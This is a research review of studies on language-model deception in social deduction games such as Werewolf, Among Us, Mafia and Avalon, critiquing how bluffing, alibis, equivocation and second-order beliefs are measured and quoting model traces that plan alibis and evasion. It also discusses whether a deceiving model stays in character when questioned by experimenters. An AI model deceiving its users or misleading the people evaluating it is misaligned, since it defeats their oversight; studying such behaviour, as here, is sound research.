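In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), language models play characters locked in a text-based house with a hidden key, and one of them is a killer. Anyone in the room during a murder knows who did it. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement, then vote on whom to banish. In one game, a witness named Sally reported that she had seen Lena kill Bryce in the hallway. Lena, who was the killer, replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time and that Sally was trying to frame her. The third player, Tim, found Sally more convincing.

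To measure what such denials achieve, O'Gara ran games with and without discussion. When GPT-3 Curie, an early OpenAI model, played the innocent players, witnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it. Witnesses can't learn anything new about who did it from discussion, so O'Gara attributes the drop to deception. But the longer prompt may also have confused these witnesses, who got the killer wrong 18% of the time even when nobody had lied to them. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted correctly, whatever the killer said. Discussion still helped the innocent side overall, because players who had seen nothing learned from those who had. With Curie, players banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without.

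More advanced models were usually better killers, although GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most measures. The more advanced models killed in front of witnesses about as often as weaker ones did. Their advantage showed up mainly in the votes of players who had seen nothing and had to rely on the discussion, which suggests that they were better at deflecting suspicion when they spoke. But *Hoodwinked* has no traces, so it is unclear whether the model playing Lena considered what Tim believed. Killers in most murder stories also deny their crimes, so the model could have written a false denial just by following that pattern.

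### The first recorded reasoning

*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* did record private text in the same year. Its Werewolf prompt ended by asking GPT-3.5 to write out its thoughts step by step before it spoke. The paper reports many examples of what it calls camouflage. One werewolf began the day with "As a villager, I have nothing to share now." A seer who had learned at night that Player 1 was a werewolf warned the others without revealing how it knew, saying instead that Player 1 was suspicious for talking so much.

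The researchers say they did not explicitly program these behaviors, but their prompt included basic strategy advice and a list of questions for each role. When they let the model write its own questions, it produced much the same ones for every role, so they supplied better ones, including reminders to anticipate the consequences of revealing a role. When the model weighs those consequences in a trace, it is therefore partly responding to the prompt.

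*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) records players' bids to speak alongside their private reasoning. Before each turn, every player bids from 0 to 4 for the right to speak. In one game, the seer exposed a werewolf named Ginger. Ginger and her partner Jackson both bid 4, while everybody else bid 0 or 2, and both werewolves wrote in their private reasoning that they aimed to defend Ginger. The top bid is meant for players whom somebody has just addressed, which is enough to explain Ginger's bid. Jackson's bid is more interesting because the seer had exposed only Ginger. It fits his stated aim, but that aim concerns only what he wants, not what anybody believes.

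After every statement, the software also asked the players how they would vote then, and kept the answers out of their memories. Researchers can check a bluff's predicted effect against these votes. In another game, the seer accused a werewolf named Derek, who invented a role for himself and accused somebody else. An undecided villager then turned against Derek, but the doctor kept suspecting the seer until another player defended her. A trace predicting that "the village" would doubt the seer would have been right about the doctor, at least for a while, but wrong about the villager.

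Recording private reasoning is now routine. *Game Arena* (2026), which has models compete in several games, has them write their reasoning alongside their actions in eight-player Werewolf.

Not every werewolf "thought" in this literature came from a model. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) includes one in which a werewolf reasons that Player 8 is probably the real seer, and that a rival claim to be the seer would create a conflict with Player 8 "in the eyes of the villagers". The example neatly combines a goal, a predicted effect and an audience, but the text introduces it as what the player's thinking "might be", so it is the researchers' own illustration.

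The models in their tests did much worse. Human raters accepted only 24.8% of the speeches GPT-3.5 gave as a werewolf and 66.7% of GPT-4's, and Wu and colleagues report that the models often revealed their role. They then added a separate program, trained on 18,800 human games and on self-play, to decide what to claim about each player. When GPT-4 only had to put those decisions into words, the raters accepted 96.2% of the werewolf speeches. GPT-4 could evidently write an acceptable false claim when the other program chose it, so a well-written bluff is poor evidence that the model that wrote it also planned it.

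### The Among Us sandbox

Among Us is a video game set on a spaceship. In the paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built on an earlier text version of the game to study deception that arises from a player's goals. Five crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks. Two impostors, who know each other's roles, kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks, and only they can travel through the vents that link some rooms. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds and then votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the 50-step time limit.

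Golechha and Garriga-Alonso removed the examples and deceptive personalities that the earlier version had given its players, and kept the rules and objectives. Their prompt points the impostor toward lying without ever telling it to lie. It tells the impostor to "craft your speech carefully" in meetings because the players will vote to eject a suspect. It also warns that if the impostor kills someone in front of others, everyone in the room will know who did it. Both passages concern what other players know or believe, so a model may mention suspicion in its trace only because the prompt raised the subject.

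On every turn the model fills in three fields. The first is a condensed memory of what has happened, which it gets back on the next turn. The second is a thinking process, in which the model is told to plan thoroughly and think carefully about how to win. The third is an action from a list, such as moving, killing, venting or speaking. The first two fields are the trace. Other players see only the action, and only if they are in a position to see it.

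Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 400 games between two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, received the player's memory, thought, action and true role, and scored the steps from 1 to 10 for awareness, planning, lying and deception. Lying covers only factually false statements, so an impostor who truthfully describes its movements isn't lying. Deception covers any attempt to mislead for an advantage.

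The scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, with few between 3 and 7. After checking the scores by hand, the researchers decided that they worked as yes-or-no labels, and later used them to test probes on a model's activations. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, but the deception label still lines up very closely with being an impostor, as one would expect when the judge has access to the impostors' identities and plans. The label therefore adds little to the role assignment, and it can't separate an impostor that tracks the crewmates' beliefs from one that doesn't.

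The largest experiment used 2,054 games with 18 models and the Elo system, which chess players use to rate one another. Every model starts at 1500. An impostor with rating R_i, playing crewmates whose average rating is R_c, has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

and its new rating is R_i + 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates averaging 1500 should win 64% of the time. It gains about 12 points if it does win and loses about 20 if it doesn't. The researchers call the impostors' ratings "Deception Elo" and compute a separate "Detection Elo" for crewmates.

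Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models, but as crewmates they did about as well as smaller models without reasoning training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that models in 2025 were improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. That may be right, but Deception Elo counts only wins. An impostor that is good at finding lone crewmates and leaving the room unseen will earn a high rating without persuading anybody, and better planning would help it do so. *Hoodwinked* came closer to measuring persuasion because it looked at whose votes had changed.

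### Three traces, sentence by sentence

The reasoning in real traces can be split into a goal, an attributed belief and a predicted effect, as in the earlier werewolf example.

The first trace comes from the Among Us sandbox. Player 4, an impostor, is alone in the Electrical room near the start of a game. The software has assigned it a pretend task, fixing the wiring in another room, Security. The second is from *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*. A witch on the villagers' side is deciding whether to use her one bottle of poison. The third is by Finley, a mafia member in games that Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Hidden in Plain Text*. Night has ended, Finley's partner Sidney has voted for Kennedy, and the program prompts Finley to vote.

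| Player | Private text, shortened | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | The assigned task can serve "as an alibi" for going to Security | Predicted effect: the others will accept the task as a reason |
| Impostor | The vent helps it "maintain a low profile" and perhaps surprise a crewmate | Goal and predicted effect |
| Impostor | The cameras in Security would be useful, if it can use them "without arousing suspicion" | Goal |
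| Impostor | Its main objective is to find an isolated crewmate | Goal |
| Witch | She wants to poison somebody she suspects | Goal |
| Witch | Player 4 voted to kill her, which is suspicious | Her own first-order belief |
| Witch | Player 4 may be a villager who "was influenced by other players" | Attributed belief, as a possibility |
| Mafia member | Sidney's vote signals "an intent to lynch Kennedy" | Attributed intention |
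| Mafia member | Finley "suspects Kennedy" for copying other people's questions | A first-order belief, attributed to itself |

The impostor's trace looks the most like a plan to deceive. On the previous turn, the impostor had already noted that it could claim to be working on its task if somebody saw it. An alibi makes sense only if others may wonder where a player was, so the trace implies some idea of an audience. But it mentions particular crewmates only to record where they went, not what any of them thinks, so it fails the attribution test.

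The plan also fails if a crewmate is in Security when Player 4 climbs out of the vent. Only impostors can use vents, so the crewmate would know Player 4 was an impostor, whatever task it had there. The memory field accounts for three of the five crewmates, and the other two could be anywhere. Player 4 uses the word "alibi" in its trace but takes the vent without considering whether either of them might see it come out. A player that kept track of who could see what would probably have considered this.

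The witch does better at attributing beliefs to another player. She considers that one particular player may have voted against her because others had misled him. She then poisons him without explaining why she set that possibility aside. She may have judged it unlikely, or it may have had no bearing on her choice, and the text is consistent with both. This trace comes from a version of the system without its usual summary of the situation, and the researchers call the reasoning ambivalent.

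In the strangest trace, Finley treats the night's kill as a daytime vote and reasons as a bystander would. Mafia members in these games know everybody's role, and Finley's prompt includes the fact that Kennedy is an innocent bystander, so Finley has no reason to suspect Kennedy. The vote for Kennedy is still a good one for a mafia member, since it matches Sidney's, but the stated reason for it makes no sense. Kao and colleagues took the trace as a sign that their wording had confused the model, and changed the prompt to say "lynch" by day and "kill" by night. The trace is also a small warning about faithfulness, because if Finley had given a sensible reason for the same vote, nobody would have had cause to doubt it.

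Three examples can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers picked them for other purposes. They do show that a player can write down goals without attributing a belief to a named player. Two of the players write down goals freely, but the only belief attributed to a named player appears in the trace of a player who isn't bluffing.

### What the players say in public

Impostors' public statements are mostly vague, though one might expect them to be specific if impostors planned their bluffs around what particular crewmates believed. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Meta's Llama 3.2, using four to eight players and the same memory, thinking and action fields. They used Google's Gemini to classify what the players said in meetings. Of the statements labeled deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation,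 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment, or withholding relevant facts. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. In a typical equivocation, the speaker says they were near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened.

The number of deceptive statements of each kind that impostors made did not predict who won, and the mix of kinds was about the same in games they won and lost. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections in a game (a rank correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger read as a response to social pressure. The increase may instead reflect the amount of talk. Players are ejected only at meetings, and every meeting adds three rounds of statements, so games with more ejections should contain more statements of most kinds.

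Gemini also sorted 34,882 statements by what they were meant to do. About 98% were directives, which try to get the listener to do something, such as check Electrical next. Impostors made slightly more factual claims than crewmates (1.7% against 0.5%), mainly to deny or explain things. Human players had also noticed frequent directives from an earlier model, GLM-3. In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), eight students each played five games of Werewolf with it, and all reported that the model players were easy to spot because they kept urging others to provide information and didn't analyze the game themselves.

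This makes the equivocation harder to interpret. A werewolf who says "let's hear from everyone" may be avoiding the subject on purpose, or the model may always talk that way. Milkowski and Weninger favor the explanation that developers penalize outright falsehoods during training but not vagueness. Their experiment used a single model, so it doesn't test this. They also report types of deception for crewmates, who have no role to hide, so the classifier was presumably detecting vagueness in general as well as attempts to mislead.

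Vagueness can be a tactic. GPT-4 werewolves in *Werewolf Arena* tended to sow doubt with collaborative-sounding questions, such as asking whether anyone else had noticed how keen Mason was to prove himself. Villagers played by Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to treat this long-winded style as suspicious, so it often backfired. A werewolf that tracked the villagers' reactions might have changed its style. But Bailis and colleagues ran only ten games between these two models and present the pattern as an observation from the logs.

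Other set-ups produce bolder statements. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which studies impostors played by models that also process images, catalogs many of them. Impostors invent alibis, claim to have seen somebody else acting suspiciously, cite a consensus that doesn't exist ("we all saw…"), or accuse their own partner to look credible. The paper also lists partial admissions that begin "I know I look suspicious, but..." as a form of equivocation. Taken literally, those words express a second-order belief, namely the speaker's belief that the others suspect them. But they are also a stock phrase, and a model can produce them without having checked whether anybody suspects it.

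### Do models hide better than people?

Kao and colleagues compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 games played by people. Every game had two mafia members, and the model games had ten players. Each model decided when to send a message instead of taking turns, which is closer to how people chat. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects. It found at least one of the two mafia members in 52.3% of the model games and 58.6% of the human games. Random guessing would have scored 37.8% and 40.3%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

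The numbers don't support that conclusion. If each game counts once, the gap of six points is roughly half of one standard error. The percentages are averages over transcripts cut off after the first, second, third and fourth day. By the fourth day the order had reversed, with 78% for the models and 62.5% for people, though few games lasted that long. The transcripts also differ greatly in length. Messages averaged 110 words for models and about six for people, and the average model game contained about seventy times as much text. Kao and colleagues reply that more days of transcript made the detector more accurate, which suggests that length alone didn't overwhelm it. But style could still matter, because GPT-4 Turbo may find it harder to tell one GPT-4o player from another.

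A deeper problem with using detection to measure skill is that a mafia member can talk like a bystander, and so be hard to detect, for several reasons. It may have worked out what bystanders expect to hear. It may also talk much the same way in every role, or have lost track of which side it is on, as Finley did. The detector's score would be low in all of these cases, but only the first would involve reasoning about what other players believe.

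### Letting the speaker label the lie

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had models play eight-player Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it worked by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The speaker also gives a reason, which could in principle separate a deliberate omission from an honest mistake, a difference that an outside judge has to guess at. The other players rate the same statement for deceptiveness.

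The published figures conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, but the results by role cover only 324 statements. In those results, werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, and villagers labeled 107 of their 150 (71%), although villagers have nothing to hide. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions. Whichever totals are right, the label doesn't measure attempts to hide a role, because villagers applied it to themselves almost as often as werewolves did.

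Results about deception depend on how statements are labeled. *WOLF* scores the other players' suspicions against the speaker's own report, and they agree only 52% of the time. That figure could mean that the listeners are bad at spotting lies, that the speakers are bad at labeling them, or both. It is also unclear which lies work best, because *WOLF* says that omissions tend to go unnoticed and fabrications get caught, but in its results listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications. The speaker also knows that it will have to assess its own honesty, which may change what it says, as *WOLF* acknowledges.

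### The role, the judge and the training text

As with the invented werewolf trace, the role prompt already supplies most of an impostor's goals. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept a version of this point, describing their sandbox as a measure of how well a model can deceive, not how willing it is to deceive without a role that requires it. On the question of beliefs, only attributions and predictions about other players can add much to what the role supplies, and the impostor's trace above contained no attributions and only minimal predictions.

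Counting those parts over thousands of traces would need a judge, and a judge may respond to wording. GPT-4o-mini reads a player's role and private thoughts before scoring its deception. A player that writes "alibi" and "without arousing suspicion" could get a high score from such a judge even if its plan ignores who is in the next room. One could test for this by giving the judge the same step with a different role attached, or with the thoughts removed, and measuring how much the score changes. Agreement with human coders is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because the humans read the same words and could have responded to the same surface features. In Milkowski and Weninger's check on 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders on the type of deception 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

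Counting words by machine removes the need for a judge, but it doesn't establish that the counts measure deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), an analysis of Chinese Werewolf games written by models, uses word categories from research on how people lie. It cautions that the human studies do not validate those categories as measures of deception by a language model.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think models probably know from training that deception helps in Among Us, but note that developers' secrecy about training data makes this hard to check. They argue that the details of each game are new, so the model still has to adapt its deception to the situation. The trip through the vent suggests that it sometimes does this poorly.

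*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* tried to test for this in 2023 by replacing the role names in its prompts with unrelated ones, so that a werewolf became a "pretty girl", and in some cases with names of opposite meaning. The paper reports that similar strategic behavior still appeared, but gives no counts. If the result holds, the word "werewolf" isn't what triggers the behavior. But a small group still killed somebody every night and everyone still voted by day, so a model could recognize the game under any names. The "pretty girl" also still needed to avoid being voted out, so advice on playing a werewolf still applied.

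## Asking the players what the others believe

Models playing werewolves or impostors rarely write down what a particular player believes, but an experimenter can ask them. Karpov and colleagues pause the game and ask their questions in a copy of the player's conversation, so the original player never sees them. Asking a person "Who suspects you?" mid-game would probably make them start to worry about it, but the question can't affect how the model plays because it isn't in the model's history.

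Software can check a player's answers about roles against the true roles, but to check an answer about another player's belief, it has to question a copy of that other player. If Player 3 answers that Player 1 suspects it, the software asks a copy of Player 1, at the same point in the game, what role it thinks Player 3 has. Agreement shows only that Player 3 predicted what the copy of Player 1 would report, but software can run this check thousands of times.

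### Guessing intentions in Avalon

*InterIntent* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, asked models about other players' intentions instead, and only after the game had ended. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played five-player Avalon. Before speaking, each player picked two or three intentions from a fixed list, such as raising concerns about somebody who had been on a failed mission. It then considered how the others might interpret its statement and could revise its choice. The models later guessed other players' intentions from their speeches alone, and these guesses were scored against the recorded choices. The models trailed human guessers by about 20%.

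Those models are long out of date, and the answer key was flawed. Human raters judged that only 47.5% of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8% of GPT-4's carried out the chosen intentions well. Nobody can recover an intention from a speech that doesn't express it, so this flaw lowers everyone's score, but it doesn't explain why the humans did better. An intention is also only a goal, so a player can correctly guess that an opponent means to defend itself without knowing whom the opponent thinks it has to convince.

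In newer work on Avalon, *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 traces for a loyal player called the Investigator. Each trace gives a level of suspicion for every other player and a written second-order belief for the strongest suspects. In one, the Investigator infers that a suspect expects ambiguity to delay an accusation. The traces correctly identified both evil players by the end of 93.2% of games, and a small model trained on them matched Claude Opus 5.5 at finding evil players.

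But no player held the belief about ambiguity. The software had assigned the suspect a tactic called "defensive disclosure", and a language model wrote a line of dialogue to fit it. Nothing in the game can confirm what the Investigator writes about the suspect's expectations, although the true roles can confirm its suspicions.

### Predicting suspicion in MafiaScope

Karpov and colleagues question the players during seven-player games of Mafia. After each public statement, a copy of every living player guesses the others' roles with a confidence from 0 to 100, ranks the others by suspicion, and predicts who trusts or suspects that player. The predictions are therefore checked against reports from players who are still trying to win.

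To check whether the questions leaked into the game, the researchers searched 113,794 messages in the players' histories and found no trace of them. They also compared games with and without the questions. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questions and 89 of 120 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-percentage-point drop in the Mafia's win rate to a 7-point rise, so this comparison alone can't rule out a moderate effect. The message search is more reassuring, because the questions can't affect how players act if the players never see them.

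The main results come from 30 games that a DeepSeek model played in Russian. In 5,301 cases, the researchers could pair one player's prediction of another's attitude with the other player's own report. The players predicted 1,105 times that somebody suspected them, but the paired reports showed suspicion only 420 times.

These totals don't show how many predictions were right, but at least 685 of the predictions of suspicion (62%) were false alarms, because there were only 420 real suspicions. A player that always answered "nobody suspects me" would have been wrong only 420 times. The predictions were poor estimates of what the others would report, but they may still be useful, since a Mafia member might reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed threat.

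Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A player predicts whether another player suspects it, but the other player reports a role guess, which counts as suspicion only if the guess is "Mafia" with a confidence of at least 50. A player with vague doubts may answer "unknown", as players did for 91.6% of role guesses in the opening round. In one game that the researchers describe in detail, two Mafia members, Logan and Finley, criticized a player named Gray. Another player, Bailey, then made Gray its top suspect and later voted against Gray, who lost the vote. Yet Bailey's role report still called Gray a villager, and its confidence fell only from 80 to 75. If Gray had predicted that Bailey suspected it, the prediction would have been scored as a false alarm.

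Deception can also produce false alarms. Mafia members know who is innocent, so a Mafia member who reports truthfully never suspects a villager. If Logan, a Mafia member, publicly accuses Gray, a villager, and Gray concludes that Logan suspects it, Gray has misread Logan as Logan intended. The totals combine both sides, so they don't show how often this happened. They also don't show how well Mafia members judged the villagers' suspicions, the figure that matters most for bluffing.

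### Votes, repeated questions and confidence

The players' own suspicions did predict their votes. In 176 of 204 votes (86.3%), players outside the Mafia voted for the player they had just ranked as most suspicious, compared with 23.5% expected from random choice. These rankings are first-order beliefs, so the result is not evidence that anyone tracked what others thought, but it does show that a copy's answer can be informative about the original player, which never saw the question. However, Karpov and colleagues scored the second-order predictions against role reports, not these rankings, and Bailey's two answers disagreed.

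The results vary a good deal between batches of games:

| Measure | DeepSeek, 30 games | DeepSeek, 10 other games | GPT-4o-mini, 74 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion predicted for each suspicion reported | 2.63 | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| Votes for the top suspect | 176 of 204 | 28 of 47 | 452 of 456 |
| Correct role guesses at a confidence of 80 to 100 | 61.4% | 57.7% | 49.0% |

Players overestimated suspicion in every batch, and they were overconfident about roles. In the main batch, the high-confidence guesses had an average stated confidence of 89.6%.

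Asking the same question again often produced a different answer. The researchers froze nine moments from the games and asked for the top suspect five times at each, which gives ten pairs of answers per moment. Of the 90 pairs, 42 (46.7%) disagreed. These came from the introductions (30 of 40 pairs) and the night (12 of 20). None of the 20 pairs from votes or the 10 from a single moment of discussion disagreed. Players have almost no evidence during introductions, so their answers can reasonably vary, and a single answer from that stage means little.

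Inconsistent answers limit how accurate second-order predictions can be. If two copies of Player 1 name different suspects after reading the same conversation, Player 3 can't reliably predict which name a third copy will give. The repeated question was about the players' own suspicions, so the test doesn't show how stable their predictions about others are.

Karpov and colleagues also tested what would have happened if a player had spoken differently. They chose eleven votes, eight of them against innocent players, and replaced each voter's statement with 19 alternatives. They then played the game to the end from each alternative and from the original statement. After the eight votes against innocent players, the villagers won 3 of the 60 continuations in which the voter had already named a Mafia member in its role report, and 6 of the 100 in which it hadn't. Knowing a Mafia member therefore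 seems to have helped the villagers little, but the alternatives changed both the wording and the vote, and each ran only once.

### A stated belief and the move beside it

Questioning a copy of the player keeps the questions out of the game, but then the belief and the move come from separate calls to the model. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asks for both in one response. The game is a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. On each turn, the model chooses a move and gives probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is.

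Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares that it had given a more than 50% chance of holding the royal piece, and found the piece once. Four other model configurations were right on 14% to 50% of such captures, but made only 8 to 24 each. The task was very hard, since none of the methods that Joshi tried reliably beat treating all the opponent's pieces as equally likely. Captures are also a skewed sample, because players tend to keep the royal piece where nobody can take it. The model's overconfidence is therefore a bigger fault than its failure to find the piece.

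The stated belief often had little to do with the move. In 67 of the 91 captures where Gemini had named at least two candidate squares, it captured on a square it hadn't listed. In one game, it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there. The reports in Mafia matched the votes better, as one would expect, since a villager votes mainly to remove a suspect, whereas a chess player has many reasons to capture a piece. Researchers can also supply a player's beliefs and examine how it uses them, as in work on agents like those in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026).

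### Does talking make an impostor less suspect?

A successful bluff changes what the listeners believe, so an experimenter can question them before and after it. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, does this in a benchmark called AmongUs-X, which covers 21 models and 8,718 games of Among Us. When somebody calls a meeting, every living player states the probability that each other player is an impostor. The players answer again after the discussion, just before they vote. An impostor's "deceptive efficacy" is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion:

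ΔS = (1/n) × Σ (suspicion before − suspicion after)

The sum runs over the n living crewmates, and "suspicion" is the probability each of them gives that this player is an impostor. If three crewmates start at 30%, 40% and 20% and end at 50%, 40% and 30%, the differences (start minus end) are −0.2, 0 and −0.1, and their average, ΔS, is −0.1. A positive score means that the crewmates came to suspect the impostor less on average.

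All 21 models had negative average scores, from −0.167 to −0.005, in games where every player was a copy of the same model. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone in this sense. But the model with the best score, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1, had a standard deviation of 0.15 around an average close to zero, so suspicion must have fallen in some of its meetings.

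A good bluffer should also expect a negative score against rational listeners. In the invented accusation game from earlier, the villagers start out thinking there is a 1/2 chance that the speaker is a werewolf. An equilibrium werewolf makes a false accusation half the time, which lowers that chance to 1/3. The other half of the time it stays silent, which raises the chance to 1, because a real seer always speaks. The average suspicion after its turn is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1, or 2/3. So although the werewolf plays perfectly, its efficacy is −1/6, about the same as the worst score in AmongUs-X.

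The same holds whenever listeners know how each role tends to behave and update by Bayes' rule. Their average suspicion of a real impostor can't fall, so the best average score an impostor can get is zero. An impostor can average above zero only if listeners misjudge how impostors talk.

The score also reflects everything else that happens in the discussion. If a witness reports seeing the impostor climb out of a vent, suspicion will rise whatever the impostor says. Suppose it would have risen by 0.3 without a defense and rises by only 0.1 with one. The defense reduced suspicion by 0.2, but ΔS is still −0.1. Isolating the effect of the defense would require replaying the meeting with the impostor silent.

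When copies of one model play each other, the model's score as an impostor also depends on how well it judges others as a crewmate. Models that judged roles more accurately as crewmates were less effective as impostors (a correlation of −0.75), as one would expect if they faced crewmates who were harder to fool.

### Lies from a menu

Mirakhor found that impostors in the original simulator sometimes confessed to killings or failed to produce a usable alibi, and changed the simulator to help them. After a kill, the software chooses a room for a false alibi. At the meeting, it gives the impostor three possible lies: using the alibi, framing a crewmate, or claiming to have seen the victim alive somewhere else. The model picks one and words it. A filter rejects confessions and claims that the speaker couldn't support, and the model gets up to two more tries. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors'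 statements contained a deceptive alibi, up from 17.8%.

Because the impostors had prepared lies, the lack of a story is less likely to explain the negative scores. This help also makes the benchmark a poor guide to how models plan their own bluffs, because the software does much of the work of finding a story that fits the map and what the others may have seen. That is the part of planning that most requires thinking about other players.

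The menu may even have made the impostors look more suspicious. It contains only concrete falsehoods, whereas the impostors in Milkowski and Weninger's games mostly equivocated. Concrete claims are easier to check, and AmongUs-X helps the crewmates check them by comparing what players say about their locations with its own records. It can then add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. An impostor that would otherwise have been vague may therefore tell a lie that the software exposes. Measuring efficacy with and without the menu and the lie detection would show how large this effect is.

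### Do ratings based on wins capture deception?

Mirakhor also paired 20 of the models against each other in 6,798 games and calculated each one's impostor rating as the log-odds of its win rate in that role. These ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22, with a confidence interval that includes zero) and somewhat better with a score that combines kills and survival (0.47). Crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with the accuracy of the models' beliefs about roles.

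This supports the earlier doubt about Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Deception Elo, which also counts only wins. But the contrast between deception and survival is less clear than the pooled figures suggest. The games came in four set-ups, with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Within these set-ups, rating correlated with efficacy at 0.36, 0.07, 0.48 and 0.33, and with the survival score at 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.43, which is similar in three of the four. In games between copies of one model, the correlation between efficacy and the impostors' win rate was 0.65, although the thesis describes the relationship as flat. That figure probably overstates how much deception helps, because weak listeners both lose more games and suspect their impostors less. Win rate is still a poor measure of deception, but these results don't establish that deception does little to help impostors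 win.

These results also depend on the probabilities the players reported. In the games between different models, those probabilities were off by only about 0.01 on average, which Mirakhor takes as evidence that they are faithful. But only about 2% of the players being judged in those games were impostors, although the rules imply 20% to 40%, so a player that answered "2%" every time would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. In games between copies of one model, where the share of impostors was close to what the rules imply, the average error was 0.106.

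For the 11 models with public weights, Mirakhor also measured belief by asking "Is this player the impostor?" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In games between copies of one model, these figures correlated at only 0.34 with the probabilities the same models stated. Two reasonable ways of measuring a model's belief about the same player at the same moment can therefore give quite different results.

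Deceptive efficacy describes what the crewmates think of the impostor, but not what the impostor believes they think. The impostors also answer questions about who the impostors are, which they already know. If they also estimated how much each crewmate suspected them, researchers could compare those estimates with the crewmates' own probabilities. That would directly test the second-order beliefs a bluffer needs.

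### What an accusation does to its listeners

A whole discussion mixes many statements, so Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolate one at a time in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright, from 200 games of Werewolf between language models. For each message, they showed another model the game up to that point, from the viewpoint of a surviving player on the village's side. The model first rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then read the message and reported how far each belief had shifted, also from −3 to +3.

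Across 40 configurations of open models, the effect of an accusation depended most on whether the listener already trusted the accuser. If it did, its suspicion of the target rose by an average of 0.94 when the accuser was a villager and 0.96 when the accuser was on the werewolves' side. If it distrusted the accuser, the increases were 0.33 and 0.14. Open models with at least 30 billion parameters were less easily persuaded. When a werewolf they distrusted made an accusation, they became slightly less suspicious of the target (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (0.47).

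In a preliminary test of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, direct accusations by werewolves backfired on average, lowering suspicion of the target by 0.13 and raising suspicion of the accuser by 0.50. These models still followed accusers they trusted, though less strongly than the open models did.

These results could be used to check the predictions that bluffers write down. In the invented Werewolf game, Player 3 predicts that a counter-claim will make the villagers doubt Player 4. That will probably happen if the villagers trust Player 3. If they already distrust Player 3 and are as discerning as the frontier models, the accusation will probably hurt Player 3 instead. A werewolf that makes the same prediction in both situations isn't accounting for its listeners' beliefs. Yang and colleagues studied only listeners, so it is still unknown whether speakers notice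 the difference.

The second question includes the model's first answer to keep the focus on what the message changed. The researchers acknowledge that this could anchor the second answer to the first. Asking for a "shift" right after an accusation might also encourage the model to report one, but the most common response was no change.

### Would a werewolf tell the experimenter the truth?

A copy of a model playing a werewolf still has the werewolf's instructions, including any to hide its role. Because the question comes in the same conversation as the game, the model may treat its answer as public and stay in character unless the prompt specifies that other players won't see the answer.

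Karpov and colleagues warn that Mafia members' reports may be strategic, and exclude these reports from their figures on confidence and votes. Mirakhor notes that impostors may keep up a cover story in the probabilities they state, and tests calibration only for crewmates. Yang and colleagues question only players on the village's side. As a result, the best-checked reports come from players with no role to hide, and there is much less evidence about the reports of players who bluff.

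Experimenters can partly test for honesty by asking questions whose answers the deceiver knows, such as who a Mafia member's partner is. If the Mafia member tells the experimenter that its partner is a villager, it is either keeping up its cover or confused about its role, as Finley was in Kao and colleagues' games. If it names its partner correctly, it is at least willing to reveal a secret at that moment. That makes its answer about who suspects it more credible, although it could be candid and still guess wrong about who does.

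An answer can be misleading without being dishonest. MafiaScope asks players to rank the others "from most to least suspicious". A villager will naturally take this to mean who is most likely to be in the Mafia. A Mafia member already knows who is in the Mafia, so it may instead name whoever looks guiltiest to the villagers, or whoever it plans to accuse. Naming the player who looks guiltiest to the villagers would involve a second-order belief, but the experimenter couldn't tell whether the Mafia member had done that or named the player it planned to accuse.

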